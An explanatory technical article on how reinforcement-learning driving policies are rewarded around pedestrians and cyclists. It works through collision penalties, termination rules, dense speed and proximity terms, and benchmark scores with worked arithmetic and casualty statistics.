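# Reward design for learned driving policies around pedestrians and cyclists

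## How a driving policy learns from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule called the *reward function* gives each outcome a number, and training changes the program so that it collects higher scores. In automated driving, the program is a *policy*, a function (usually a neural network) that turns what the vehicle observes into steering, braking and acceleration. Reward design means writing the reward function. This is difficult around pedestrians and cyclists because a function that rewards the car for making progress must also make it worthwhile to wait for a person who might step off the kerb. Nearly all the research takes place in simulation, with simulated pedestrians and cyclists.

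### One approach to a crossing

Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian crossing at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). A van is parked beside the crossing, and someone behind it may be about to step out.

The *state* is everything in the scene that affects what happens next, including the car's position and speed, the van, the pedestrian and the direction the pedestrian is walking. The policy rarely has all of this information. For example, the pedestrian behind the van is part of the state, but the car's sensors don't detect them. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (Zhu and Zhao, 2021) discusses this problem under its standard name, partial observability. Some designers narrow the gap during training. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes a system whose driving network receives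 only a front camera image and the car's speed, while a second network, which judges the first one's choices, also receives the distances to pedestrians and vehicles.

An *action* is what the policy outputs at each time step. It may be a manoeuvre such as "yield", a path for the next few seconds, or a direct command to the pedals and steering. The choice of action limits what the policy can learn from any reward. Delavari and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In six of them, the policy has a throttle but no brake and can slow down only by easing off, so it cannot learn to make an emergency stop, however large the penalty.

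After each action the policy receives a *reward*, a single number. Training does not maximise the next reward but the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Its effect depends on the length of a time step. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a collision three seconds ahead carries a 100-point penalty. With one-second steps, the collision is the third reward in the sum and lowers the present return by 81 points. With steps of a tenth of a second, it is the thirtieth and lowers the return by less than 5 points. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 brings the reduction back to about 75 points. A designer who shortens the time step without changing $\gamma$ therefore makes the policy more short-sighted,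 even if the penalty stays the same.

An *episode* is one run of the simulation, here one trip past the crossing, and *termination* is the rule that ends it. Delavari and colleagues cite 58 papers in which a collision ends the episode. Because the car then receives no further reward, termination acts as an additional penalty if the rest of the trip would have added to the total reward. They also cite eleven papers that end the episode when the car has stood still for too long, often 30 to 60 seconds. This rule keeps the car from parking forever, but it also ends the episode when the car is correctly waiting for a long stream of people to cross.

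In an example with invented scores and no discounting, the car earns 1 point for each second at full speed and loses 100 for hitting the pedestrian. A ten-second trip with no braking and nobody stepping out returns 10. Braking and checking behind the van loses 4 points of progress, so the trip returns 6 whether or not anyone appears. A car that does not brake and hits the pedestrian in the third second returns 1 + 1 − 100 = −98. If someone steps out in one approach out of a hundred, driving on returns 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 98, or about 8.9 on average. That is more than 6, so training favours the policy that hits one person in every hundred approaches. If someone steps out in one approach out of twenty, driving on averages 4.6, so training favours braking. The level of risk the policy accepts depends on the penalty, the points lost by braking and how often simulated people step out, although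 the reward does not specify that level explicitly.

### Reward, training method and simulator

The reward sets the policy's score, including the 100 points for a collision and the 1 point per second. The simulator determines what happens after each action, including how often the pedestrian appears and whether the car can still stop. The training method, a third component, uses the scores to change the policy.

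Some training methods estimate the return that each available action would bring and then pick the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the policy directly. In the simplest version that Zhu and Zhao present, the update after each action is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability that the policy chooses action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\alpha$ for the size of the adjustment. The effect is to make an action more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. Widely used methods combine the two ideas, with one network choosing actions and another estimating their value. More than 80% of the studies that Delavari and colleagues reviewed use model-free methods, which learn from experience alone and build no internal model of how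 traffic responds. These can need thousands of episodes before they perform acceptably.

The same fault can come from the reward, the training run or the simulator. If a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, its collision penalty may be too small. The reward may also be sound, but the policy may never have tried braking at the right moment during training, or it may have practised among simulated pedestrians who always wait for cars. A larger penalty helps in the first case but may do nothing in the other two.

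### Sparse and dense signals

The commonest way to score safety is also the plainest:

$$r_t = -x\,c_t$$

where $c_t$ is 1 at a time step in which the car hits someone or something and 0 at every other step, and $x$ is a positive number that the designer picks. This is a *sparse* signal: it is zero nearly all the time. With steps of a tenth of a second, a ten-second approach to the crossing has a hundred steps. If one approach in a hundred ends in a collision, only about one safety reward in ten thousand differs from zero.

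That one number is also hard to use. It arrives at the moment of impact, but the mistake, not braking, came a second or two earlier, so the training algorithm has to work out which of the preceding actions caused the collision. Trips without a collision don't help, because a car that narrowly misses the pedestrian scores the same as one that stopped well short. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) point out this weakness in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. As the policy improves, it also has fewer collisions to learn from.

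Real roads would provide far fewer collisions to learn from. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), from the US government's road safety agency, gives the 2024 US traffic death rate as 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles. Pedestrians made up 18% of those deaths, or about one pedestrian death per 470 million miles driven. Less serious collisions are more frequent, but no developer could responsibly let a policy learn from those either.

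A *dense* signal gives the policy a number at many time steps, such as a fixed reward for each metre of progress or a deduction that grows as the time to collision shrinks (the seconds until car and pedestrian would meet if both kept their speed and direction). Designers often add dense terms as reward shaping, which is extra reward that guides learning towards a behaviour. The car then gets feedback on every approach, including the uneventful ones. However, a dense term usually measures a proxy for what the designer cares about. Abouelazm and colleagues note that a reward for speed or distance travelled also rewards a car for driving away from its destination.

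Many reward functions combine a dense reward for progress with a sparse penalty for collisions. Early in training, a policy using such a function may collect thousands of small rewards for moving before it encounters a pedestrian, so it learns to move long before it learns to stop.

### What sets pedestrians and cyclists apart

People on foot and on bicycles are called *vulnerable road users* because they have no vehicle body, seat belt or airbag to protect them. An impact at a speed that would only dent another car can injure them severely. According to NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026), 7,080 pedestrians died on US roads in 2024 and an estimated 71,635 were injured. Pedestrians made up 3% of the injured and 18% of the dead. Among people killed or injured, about one in 11 pedestrians died, compared with about one in 74 of everyone else. The comparison does not hold speed constant, so some of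 the gap may reflect where the crashes happened, but the gap is too wide for a reward that gives every collision the same penalty to look reasonable.

Pedestrians and cyclists are also harder to predict. A pedestrian can stop, turn back or break into a run within a stride, and a cyclist may swerve around a pothole or an opening car door. Both are small enough for a parked van to hide completely. In 2024, 73% of US pedestrian deaths happened away from intersections and 76% happened in the dark, so a policy that behaves well only at well-lit intersections does not cover the conditions in which most of these deaths occur.

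In many countries, a driver must by law give way to a person at a marked crossing. A car that forces the person to step back breaks this rule, but a collision penalty does not apply because the car has not touched anyone. Cyclists are entitled to share the carriageway, and a car may spend minutes behind one, so the reward also has to cover following distance, passing distance and the decision not to pass.

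NHTSA estimates that total US road deaths fell by about 6.7% in 2025, to 36,640. Cyclist deaths rose 4%, while pedestrian deaths fell 8%, which implies roughly 6,500 pedestrians killed. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026), which the Governors Highway Safety Association compiled from states' preliminary data, projects 6,732 pedestrian deaths, still 5% above the pre-pandemic level. Of the cyclists killed in 2024, 81% died in urban areas, according to NHTSA's *Bicyclists and Other Cyclists*. In Great Britain, government statistics released in November 2026 and reported in road.cc's *Cycling deaths on UK roads down by 11%* (2026) show that fewer cyclists were killed but serious collisions involving cyclists rose. For the European Union, the European Commission's *Road safety statistics for 2025 confirm drop in EU road deaths* (2026) gives 19,350 deaths among all road users.

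### The rewards that researchers use

Published reward functions reflect little of this difference. Delavari and colleagues sorted the rewards in the CARLA studies by type, and the number of papers they cite for each type gives a rough ranking.

| Reward term | What it scores | Papers cited |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Contact with a vehicle, pedestrian or object | 72 |
| Speed control | Keeping to a desired speed | 59 |
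| Deviation | Distance from the lane centre or planned path | 38 |
| Heading alignment | Pointing along the lane or towards the next waypoint | 31 |
| Goal | Reaching the destination | 26 |
| Steering cost | Abrupt or large steering commands | 21 |
| Close-obstacle distance | Keeping clear of nearby obstacles | 3 |
| Time to collision | Being close to an imminent collision | 2 |
| Pedestrian near miss | A pedestrian inside a set safety buffer | 1 |

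The collision term, as they define it, covers vehicles, pedestrians and objects. Only the last row is specific to pedestrians, and no row is specific to cyclists. The common dense terms concern the car's own speed and its position in the lane, so in the crossing example they would give the policy constant feedback on how well it maintained these as it drove towards the pedestrian.

Abouelazm and colleagues divide rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and they found much the same pattern in a smaller set of papers. They cite twelve papers for a flat collision penalty and two for a penalty that varies with who or what the car hits, with one paper cited for both. Most of the papers add the terms together, so enough progress can outweigh a safety loss. None changes its reward with the driving context, so a metre of progress earns the same reward on an empty road as beside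 a school. Two papers penalise hard braking to improve comfort, and this penalty also applies when the car makes an emergency stop for a child.

A reward term for pedestrians has no effect if the simulator contains none. Delavari and colleagues describe a policy that learned to avoid poles and fences but never trained with moving vehicles or pedestrians, and they note that most decision-making modules leave out pedestrians, bicycles and scooters. Exceptions include a study with 30 vehicles and 50 pedestrians in one small simulated town, and another in which a parked van hides a person about to cross.

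### Where reinforcement learning enters a driving system

A policy can train *from scratch*, starting from random parameters, as in much of the CARLA research. It then learns everything it does near a pedestrian from the reward and the simulator, so omissions in either directly affect its driving. Training from scratch remains largely a research method. Delavari and colleagues found that most of the studies put off testing on real roads, and that controllers trained in simulation have failed in real-world layouts.

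A policy can also start with *imitation learning*, in which it copies recorded human drivers and picks up some of their habits around people, such as slowing near a crossing. Copying works well in situations that the recordings cover. Elsewhere, as Zhu and Zhao explain, small errors compound and carry the car into states that no recorded driver was in. Careful drivers brake early, so their recordings contain few examples of a car still doing 36 km/h eight metres from a pedestrian, but a policy that brakes slightly late ends up in that position. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning lets the policy practise such situations in simulation and scores the outcomes. One system in the CARLA review learns first from expert demonstrations and then refines its policy by reinforcement learning.

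When a policy learns from both demonstrations and rewards, the reward is only needed to correct driving that is already passable, but combining the two causes other problems. Some hybrid methods give every demonstrated action the same high reward, although about 10% of the actions recorded from CARLA's built-in autopilot are poor. The same manoeuvre can then receive a high reward when it is demonstrated and a low one when the policy finds it by exploring. Delavari and colleagues report that this inconsistency can destabilise learning.

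In *self-play*, the policies in training also control the other simulated road users, so the traffic changes as the policies improve. Delavari and colleagues excluded training with several learning agents from their review, so their counts do not cover self-play. In self-play, the designer's rewards shape the behaviour of the traffic as well as the car. If the simulated pedestrians learn too, the designer has to decide how much reward they get for crossing and how large a penalty they get for being hit.

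## Setting the penalty for hitting a person

In the crossing example, a penalty of 100 points was too small to make braking worthwhile when someone stepped out in one approach out of a hundred. The penalty would have to exceed 392 points, or 3,992 if someone stepped out in one approach out of a thousand.

Designers also choose the penalty's form. It can be the same for every collision or vary with the car's speed or what the car hits. A collision can also end the episode or multiply the score for the whole trip by a factor below 1.

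### Whom the car hits

A flat collision penalty deducts as many points for hitting a lamp post as for hitting a child. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines ten published reward functions in detail, and three of them deduct 10 points for any collision. Another, from a policy called CIRL, deducts 100 for hitting a pedestrian, the same as for a vehicle, and 50 for anything else, such as a tree or a pole. The reward function in *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) deducts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for a vehicle.

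The ratio between the two penalties matters when the car must choose between risking one collision and another, such as when it could swerve away from a cyclist into the path of a van. If the penalty is 15 for hitting the cyclist and 10 for hitting the van, a 60% chance of hitting the cyclist carries the same expected penalty as a 90% chance of hitting the van. The US casualty figures suggest a steeper ratio, very roughly seven to one, because the share of casualties who died was nearly seven times as high among pedestrians as among everyone else. At that ratio, a 13% chance of hitting the cyclist would carry the same expected penalty as a 90% chance of hitting the van.

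Only the absolute size of the pedestrian penalty affects the more common conflict, between a person's safety and a few seconds of progress. A designer could reach a seven-to-one ratio by cutting the vehicle penalty, but the car would treat pedestrians exactly as before whenever no other vehicle was involved.

### How fast the car is going

Once a collision is unavoidable, a flat penalty gives the car no reason to brake, because it loses the same number of points at 50 km/h as at 10 km/h. The car's kinetic energy is 25 times greater at the higher speed. The person also takes nearly all of the impact. In the formula that Li and Okhrin use, each party's effective collision speed is the closing speed multiplied by the other party's share of the combined mass. For a 1,500 kg car and a 75 kg pedestrian, this gives the pedestrian 95% of the closing speed and the car 5%. They then estimate harm,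 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a curve from earlier research:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_a}}$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the effective collision speed and the three $c$ terms are empirical coefficients. Harm follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at low speeds, steeply in the middle range and slowly again near the top, where the outcome can hardly get worse. A penalty proportional to $H$ would reward braking most in the range where a small reduction in speed prevents the most injury.

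Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler speed-dependent penalty. Their policy controls only the brakes of a car driving straight towards a pedestrian at the roadside. Every tenth of a second it chooses between no braking and decelerations of 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 m/s². The reward is

$$r_t = -(\alpha d_t^2 + \beta)\,b_t - (\eta v_t^2 + \lambda)\,c_t$$

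where $d_t$ is the distance to the pedestrian along the road in metres, $b_t$ is the speed lost to braking in that step, $v_t$ is the car's speed in metres per second, and $c_t$ is 1 if a collision occurs and 0 otherwise. The first part charges the car for braking and charges more when the pedestrian is far away, so it discourages early braking. The second part is the collision penalty, with a fixed amount $\lambda$ and an amount that grows with the square of the speed. Chae and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.001, $\beta$ to 0.1, $\eta$ to 0.01 and $\lambda$ to 100.

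In training, the car started at 10 to 60 km/h. In half of the episodes, the pedestrian stepped out when the car was 1.5 to 4 seconds away and crossed at 2 to 4 m/s. In the other half, the pedestrian stayed still. The study counts a collision whenever the car comes within 3 metres of the crossing pedestrian, so its collision rates include near misses.

Collisions were too rare for stable learning. The training method, a deep Q-network, estimates the return of each braking option from a memory of 10,000 past steps, and few of those steps involved a collision. Chae and colleagues added a second memory, the "trauma memory", which held up to 1,000 collision steps. Each update then drew 32 steps from the ordinary memory and 10 from the trauma memory. The total reward settled after about 2,000 episodes with the trauma memory, while the policy kept fluctuating without it.

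They tested the trained policy in 10,000 trials at each of 16 values of time to collision, with the pedestrian always crossing.

| Time to collision when the pedestrian steps out | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9 s | 61.29% |
| 1.1 s | 18.85% |
| 1.3 s | 0.74% |
| 1.5 s to 3.9 s (13 settings) | 0% |

In most trials the car stopped about 5 metres short of the pedestrian. It never stopped unnecessarily when the pedestrian stayed at the roadside. Chae and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to high initial speeds at which even full braking came too late. The 3-metre rule also produces some collisions at low speed, because a car travelling at 3 m/s with 0.9 seconds to go is already only 2.7 metres away when the pedestrian steps out. All three settings with collisions were also outside the training range, which began at 1.5 seconds.

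The weights work well for collisions that the car can avoid. The braking penalty for a full stop from 60 km/h that begins 20 metres away is about 4 points, and the penalty for a collision at that speed is about 103. Stopping therefore has the higher expected reward once the chance of a collision exceeds about 4%.

The weights do much less for a collision that the car cannot avoid. At 60 km/h the speed-dependent part of the penalty is only 2.8 points, so hitting the pedestrian at full speed costs 102.8 and hitting them at walking pace costs 100. Suppose the collision is certain and the car could shed a small amount of speed $\delta$. Doing so costs $(0.001d^2 + 0.1)\delta$ in braking charges and reduces the later penalty by about $0.02v\delta$. Ignoring discounting, braking pays only while

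$$v > 5 + 0.05d^2$$

A car travelling at 10 m/s gains nothing by braking until the pedestrian is less than 10 metres away. At 3 metres, it gains from braking only if it is travelling faster than 5.45 m/s. The policy never gains by slowing below 5 m/s (18 km/h), however close the pedestrian is. Raising $\eta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 would lower that speed to 0.5 m/s.

The experiment does not show whether the speed term helped, because Chae and colleagues report collision rates but not impact speeds, and did not train a version with a flat penalty for comparison. The zero collision rates are evidence for a large fixed penalty combined with the trauma memory.

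LeTS-Drive, a policy for driving through crowds that Knox and colleagues reviewed, gives speed far more weight. Its collision penalty is $1000(v^2 + 0.5)$, and it has a separate penalty of 0.1 for each step in which the car speeds up or slows down. At 1 m/s, slowing by another 0.1 m/s reduces the collision penalty by 190 points, so braking lowers the total penalty until the car has almost stopped. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) rebuilt an earlier policy, Think2Drive, with a penalty of $1 + v$, which grows linearly with speed. Slowing by 1 m/s reduces this penalty by one point at any speed, whereas the reduction under a squared penalty shrinks as the car slows.

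### Ending the episode

CaRL, the policy that Jaeger and colleagues propose, relies mainly on termination. Its reward is

$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step. Each $p_t$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the reward while the car breaks a lesser rule, such as the speed limit. A collision with any object ends the episode, and $T$ deducts one further point. A whole route is worth 100 points. The reward does not distinguish a pedestrian from a vehicle or a wall.

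Under this rule, a car loses more reward the earlier in the route it hits someone. A collision 10% of the way along forfeits the remaining 90 points and adds a 1-point penalty, while one at 99% forfeits 1 point and adds the same penalty. Discounting reduces the forfeited amounts. CaRL trains on routes of about 1 km, with steps of a tenth of a second and a discount factor of 0.99. At its average test speed of 16.4 km/h, the discounted value of all future progress is only about 4.6 points, even near the start. For most of the trip, a collision therefore reduces the discounted return, which training maximises, by about 5.6 points. This loss falls towards 1 point in the last few seconds.

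Jaeger and colleagues found this weakness in nuPlan, a simulator that replays recorded traffic in 15-second scenes. A car that had finished its route had no further reward to lose, and policies drove aggressively for short-term progress. The researchers added a survival bonus, which divides 60 of the 100 available points equally among the steps and awards each share if the step passes without a terminating infraction. A car that collides loses the remaining points, including those it would have received after completing its route.

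If a reward function penalizes delay, ending the episode at a collision can make hitting someone score better than waiting, because the delay penalties stop. LeTS-Drive deducts 0.1 points every tenth of a second, so waiting two minutes for a crowd to clear loses 120 points. With a flat collision penalty of 50, hitting someone at once would lose fewer points than waiting. LeTS-Drive avoids this because its collision penalty is never below 500.

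CaRL hit few pedestrians in CARLA, with a pedestrian collision figure of 0.01, compared with 0.45 for Roach, an earlier reinforcement-learning policy, and 0.97 for the rebuilt Think2Drive. A rule-based planner with advance information about the upcoming hazard scored 0.00. The reward alone does not explain CaRL's result, because CaRL trained on 300 million samples, 30 times as many as earlier work, and all these policies received the exact positions of other road users. In nuPlan, where the simulated pedestrians follow recorded paths and do not react to the car, Jaeger and colleagues say pedestrians are particularly difficult.

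### Comparing a crash with staying parked

Knox and colleagues devised two tests that a designer can apply to a reward function before training. Both use the returns of three trips. In the first trip the car stays parked, in the second it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the third it reaches its destination. Almost anyone would rank the parked car above the crash, so a reward function passes the first test if it gives the parked trip a higher return than the crash.

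Knox and colleagues could do the calculation for nine of the ten reward functions. They left out discounting and assumed good driving up to the crash, typically on a 1 km route.

| Driving task | Parked | Crash halfway | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd (LeTS-Drive) | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |
| Intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Town, with imitation (CIRL) | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Town, CARLA's 2017 policy | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
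| Town, with a separate motion planner | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| Town, following a target speed and path | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
| Roundabout | −50 | 602 | 1,225 |
| Motorway, with overtaking | 0 | 674 | 1,358 |
| Racing video game | 0 | 532,980 | 1,065,960 |

(Knox and colleagues print −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but their formula and the success rate they derive from it both give about −2,342.)

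Only the first two rows pass. In the other seven, a car that crashes halfway gets a higher return than one that stays parked. CIRL's 100-point penalty for hitting a pedestrian is trivial, though it looks severe. The car receives a reward equal to its speed in km/h ten times a second, which adds up to 600 points per second at 60 km/h, so the penalty cancels the reward from a sixth of a second of driving.

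The second test measures how much risk a reward function accepts. It finds the *indifference point*, the success rate $p$ at which driving and staying parked have the same average return $G$:

$$p\,G_{\text{completed}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} = G_{\text{parked}}$$

For the seven functions that fail the first test there is no such point, because driving scores higher than parking even if every trip ends in a crash halfway. The point is 83.5% for the intersection policy's reward and 96.2% for LeTS-Drive's. Knox and colleagues converted these rates into distances. Driving is worthwhile if the car covers at least 0.11 km per collision under the intersection reward, or at least 1.02 km under LeTS-Drive's. For comparison, they estimated the crash rate of drunk US drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. Even under LeTS-Drive's reward, the strictest of the nine,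 driving scores higher than parking for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as those drunk drivers.

The comparison is rough because the human figures count only collisions reported to the police, and road standards don't apply to a racing game. But the gap is 2,000-fold, so the conclusion can tolerate large errors.

A stronger reservation is that a completed trip outscores a crash in every row, so a policy that can avoid a collision while giving up little reward still has reason to do so. CaRL's reward, for example, fails the first test because a parked car earns 0, a crash halfway earns 49 and a completed route earns 100. On a 1 km route, a car that drives more than 10 metres before hitting someone outscores a parked one. The CaRL policy nevertheless hit very few pedestrians. The tests show how a reward function weighs the risk that remains after the policy has learned all the ways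 to avoid collisions that give up little reward. Under CaRL's reward, that risk never makes staying parked the better choice.

The same arithmetic applies to Li and Okhrin's terminal rewards, which are 25 points for arriving and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. A parked car earns nothing, so driving beats parking when $25p > 15(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of trips that succeed. This requires a success rate above 37.5%. For collisions with vehicles, which score −10, the threshold is 28.6%. Their policy also earns dense rewards for speed and progress, which lower the threshold because the car collects some of them before it crashes. If these added 10 points to a trip that ended in a collision and 20 to a completed one, the threshold for hitting a person would fall to 10%. Li and Okhrin also limit a separately measured risk cost, so these rewards alone do not determine how much danger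 the policy may accept.

### Benchmark scores as rewards

Researchers compare driving policies on public benchmarks, and some now train directly on the benchmark's score. For those policies, the collision penalty is determined by how the benchmark scores a collision.

CARLA's leaderboard multiplies the share of the route completed by an infraction factor. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each pedestrian collision multiplied the score by 0.50, each vehicle collision by 0.60 and each collision with a static object by 0.65. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaced this with

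$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and the coefficient $c_j$ is 1.0 for pedestrians, 0.70 for vehicles and 0.60 for static objects. A completed route with one pedestrian collision scores 50 out of 100. With one vehicle collision instead, it scores 59.

CARLA changed the formula because competitors could gain by stopping early. Under the old rule, a policy that hit one pedestrian per kilometre on a 10 km route scored 5 if it stopped after the first kilometre and its first collision, and 0.1 if it finished. Under the new rule, it scores 5 after one kilometre and 9.1 at the end. This is sensible for ranking competitors, since the benchmark exists to compare cars that complete their routes. It would be dangerous in training, because such a policy would earn more reward by driving on than by stopping. The penalty also shrinks with each victim,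 from 50 points off a completed route for the first to 17 for the second and 8 for the third.

NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving, is stricter. *PlanWAM* (2026) gives the formula for its first version:

$$\text{score} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ scores collisions, $DAC$ measures whether the car stays on the drivable area, and the fraction combines time to collision, progress and comfort. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), $NC$ is 0 after an at-fault collision with another road user, 0.5 after one with a static object and 1 otherwise. An at-fault collision with a person therefore makes the whole score 0, however much progress the car makes. Hitting a car has the same effect, so this score does not distinguish people from vehicles either.

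Penalizing only "at-fault" collisions leaves some collisions unpenalized. A collision counts as at-fault if the front of the car hits something, if the other party has stopped, or if the side of the car makes contact while the car straddles lanes or has left the drivable area. A car that stays in its lane and scrapes a moving cyclist with its side can therefore receive full marks. The second version of the score also waives any term on which the recorded human driver scored 0, so a policy's collision goes unpenalized if the human's path in the same scene was also scored as causing a collision.

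Multiplying a scene's score by zero when the car hits someone prevents progress from offsetting the collision within that scene, but training maximises the average over many scenes. Under NAVSIM's first version, a perfect drive scores 1, a collision scores 0, and a stationary car with full marks for comfort and time to collision scores 7/12, or 0.58. These scores pass Knox and colleagues' first test, but the indifference point is 58%: a policy that drives perfectly in 58% of scenes and hits someone in the rest scores the same as a stationary car. A policy could therefore hit someone in four scenes out of ten, drive perfectly in the other six, and still outscore a stationary car.

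*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a policy trained with the second version's score as its reward. The training method compares several candidate drives and reinforces the better ones. If every candidate hits someone, they all score zero, so the method cannot reinforce one over another, even if one car had almost stopped. The study found that training directly on the score can make the learning signal sparse and training unstable.

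Jaeger and colleagues trained a second version of CaRL for nuPlan's score, which also falls to zero after an at-fault collision. They added time to collision, speed compliance and comfort to the reward, weighted as in the score, and doubled the number of training samples. With traffic replayed from recordings, the overall score rose from 91.25 to 93.87. The improvement came chiefly from comfort and progress, while the collision component went from 97.36 to 97.23. They advise against using this reward in general. It performed worse in CARLA because a stationary car earns the full reward for speed compliance, comfort and time to collision, and policies got stuck not driving.

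### Working back from a tolerated collision rate

A designer can also use the indifference point in reverse, starting from the collision rate that society would accept and deriving the penalty from it. If a parked car earns 0, a completed trip earns $V$ and a collision costs $x$, then driving and parking break even at

$$x = V\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If a 10 km trip is worth 1 point and the designer tolerates one collision per 10 million km, or one per million trips, the penalty should be about one million points. If the designer instead used the US rate of roughly one pedestrian death per 470 million miles, the penalty for a fatal collision would be about 76 million points.

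Knox and colleagues suggest money as a common unit for such comparisons. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a 10 km trip were worth $10 to the people involved, one death would cancel the value of 1.16 million trips, and driving would break even at one death per 11.6 million km. US traffic kills pedestrians at about a sixty-fifth of that rate. With a penalty set this way, a car would therefore earn more reward by driving than by staying parked even if it killed pedestrians far more often than US traffic does now.

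Penalties of this size make learning difficult. An untrained policy crashes constantly, and with a penalty of one million points, even a policy that completes 99% of its trips would average about −10,000 points per trip. Staying parked scores 0. The policy would have to complete 99.9999% of its trips before driving scored better than staying parked, and it can only reach that rate by practising. Training would most likely produce an over-cautious policy that never moves the car. Jaeger and colleagues kept CaRL's terminal penalty at 1 point so that the policy would not score worse for starting to drive early in training.

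A penalty this large can also make training unstable. In the update rule from the previous section, each adjustment is proportional to the return, so one collision would change the network's weights about a million times as much as one successful trip. If the designer rescales the rewards to keep the updates stable, the reward for progress shrinks to almost nothing.

Later in training, collisions become too rare to learn from. At CaRL's average speed, its 300 million samples cover about 137,000 km of driving. A policy that had reached one collision per 10 million km would have roughly a 1 in 73 chance of even one collision in that distance. The run would not provide enough data to tell it apart from a policy ten times worse. A trauma memory like that of Chae and colleagues keeps old collisions available for training, but they then make up a far larger share of each update than they do of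 the driving itself. This may make the policy more cautious than the reward implies.

To counter over-caution, Knox and colleagues propose keeping the true penalty as the definition of the task but training with a smaller one that rises as the policy improves. If a trip is worth 1 point, a policy that succeeds half the time does better by driving than by parking only if the penalty is below 1. At a success rate of 90% the limit is 9, at 99% it is 99, and at 99.9% it is 999. The designer can therefore raise the penalty about tenfold each time the failure rate falls to a tenth of its previous value, until the penalty reaches its true value. The smaller penalty is a form of reward shaping, but because it is temporary, the final policy trains on the intended reward. Knox and colleagues also suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, which would let the penalty start higher.

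They left testing this schedule to later research. The schedule also requires measuring the failure rate at each stage. The early increases need only hundreds or thousands of simulated trips. The last, to a penalty of one million, needs evidence that fewer than one trip in a million ends in a collision. By a standard statistical rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three million consecutive trips (30 million km) without a collision.

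## Making the policy slow down before danger is certain

If nobody steps out, a collision penalty gives the same score, zero, to a car that passes a parked van at walking pace and to one that passes at 50 km/h. To distinguish these approaches, designers add dense signals, which score the car at every time step. The common ones score its closeness to people, time to collision, braking, and speed relative to a target. Several of these reward the wrong speed when summed over a whole approach. The worked examples below use 0.1-second steps and no discounting.

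### A target speed that falls near people

The most direct signal deducts points for departing from a target speed:

$$r_t = -w\,|v_t - v^*_t|$$

Here $v_t$ is the car's speed, $v^*_t$ is the target and $w$ is a weight. The target might be 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) on an empty road and 4 m/s in a 20-metre zone around a person. The policy gets feedback at every step, and anyone can read the intended speed from the formula.

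Suppose $w$ is 0.1. A car that drives through the zone at 10 m/s loses 0.6 points in each of 20 steps, or 12 in total. A car that creeps through at 2 m/s loses 0.2 points per step, but it takes 100 steps and loses 20. Driving 2 m/s too slowly therefore loses more points than driving 6 m/s too fast. The term also penalises a car that has stopped because the person is now standing in its lane.

A designer can avoid this by penalising only speeds above the target and dealing with slowness separately. The total penalty still flattens out as speed rises, because a faster car leaves the zone sooner. It is 12 points at 10 m/s and only 16 at 20 m/s. If the designer squares the excess speed, the total more than triples between those two speeds.

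A target-speed term works only as well as the rule that sets the target. If the rule uses distance alone, the car slows as much for someone walking away behind a fence as for a child about to run into the road. If it counts only people the sensors detect, the target stays at 50 km/h even beside a parked van that could be hiding someone.

### A penalty for closeness

A closeness penalty deducts points whenever a person is within some distance of the car. In its simplest form, the penalty is the same for every step, which rewards the car for speeding past the person. For example, suppose the car loses 0.1 points for every step it spends in a 20-metre zone, at ten steps per second. Crossing the zone at 4 m/s takes 5 seconds and loses 5 points, while crossing it at 10 m/s takes 2 seconds and loses only 2.

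The cause is that the car pays by the second. If the penalty per second is $k v^n$ and the zone is $L$ metres long, a car at constant speed spends $L/v$ seconds inside and pays

$$k v^n \cdot \frac{L}{v} = k L\, v^{\,n-1}$$

If the penalty doesn't depend on speed ($n = 0$), the total penalty falls as speed rises. Multiplying the penalty by speed ($n = 1$) makes the total the same at every speed, and multiplying it by speed squared ($n = 2$) makes the total rise with speed. The weights in the table make all three versions equal at 10 m/s.

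| Penalty per step | Total at 4 m/s | Total at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.01 × speed | 2 | 2 |
| 0.001 × speed² | 0.8 | 2 |

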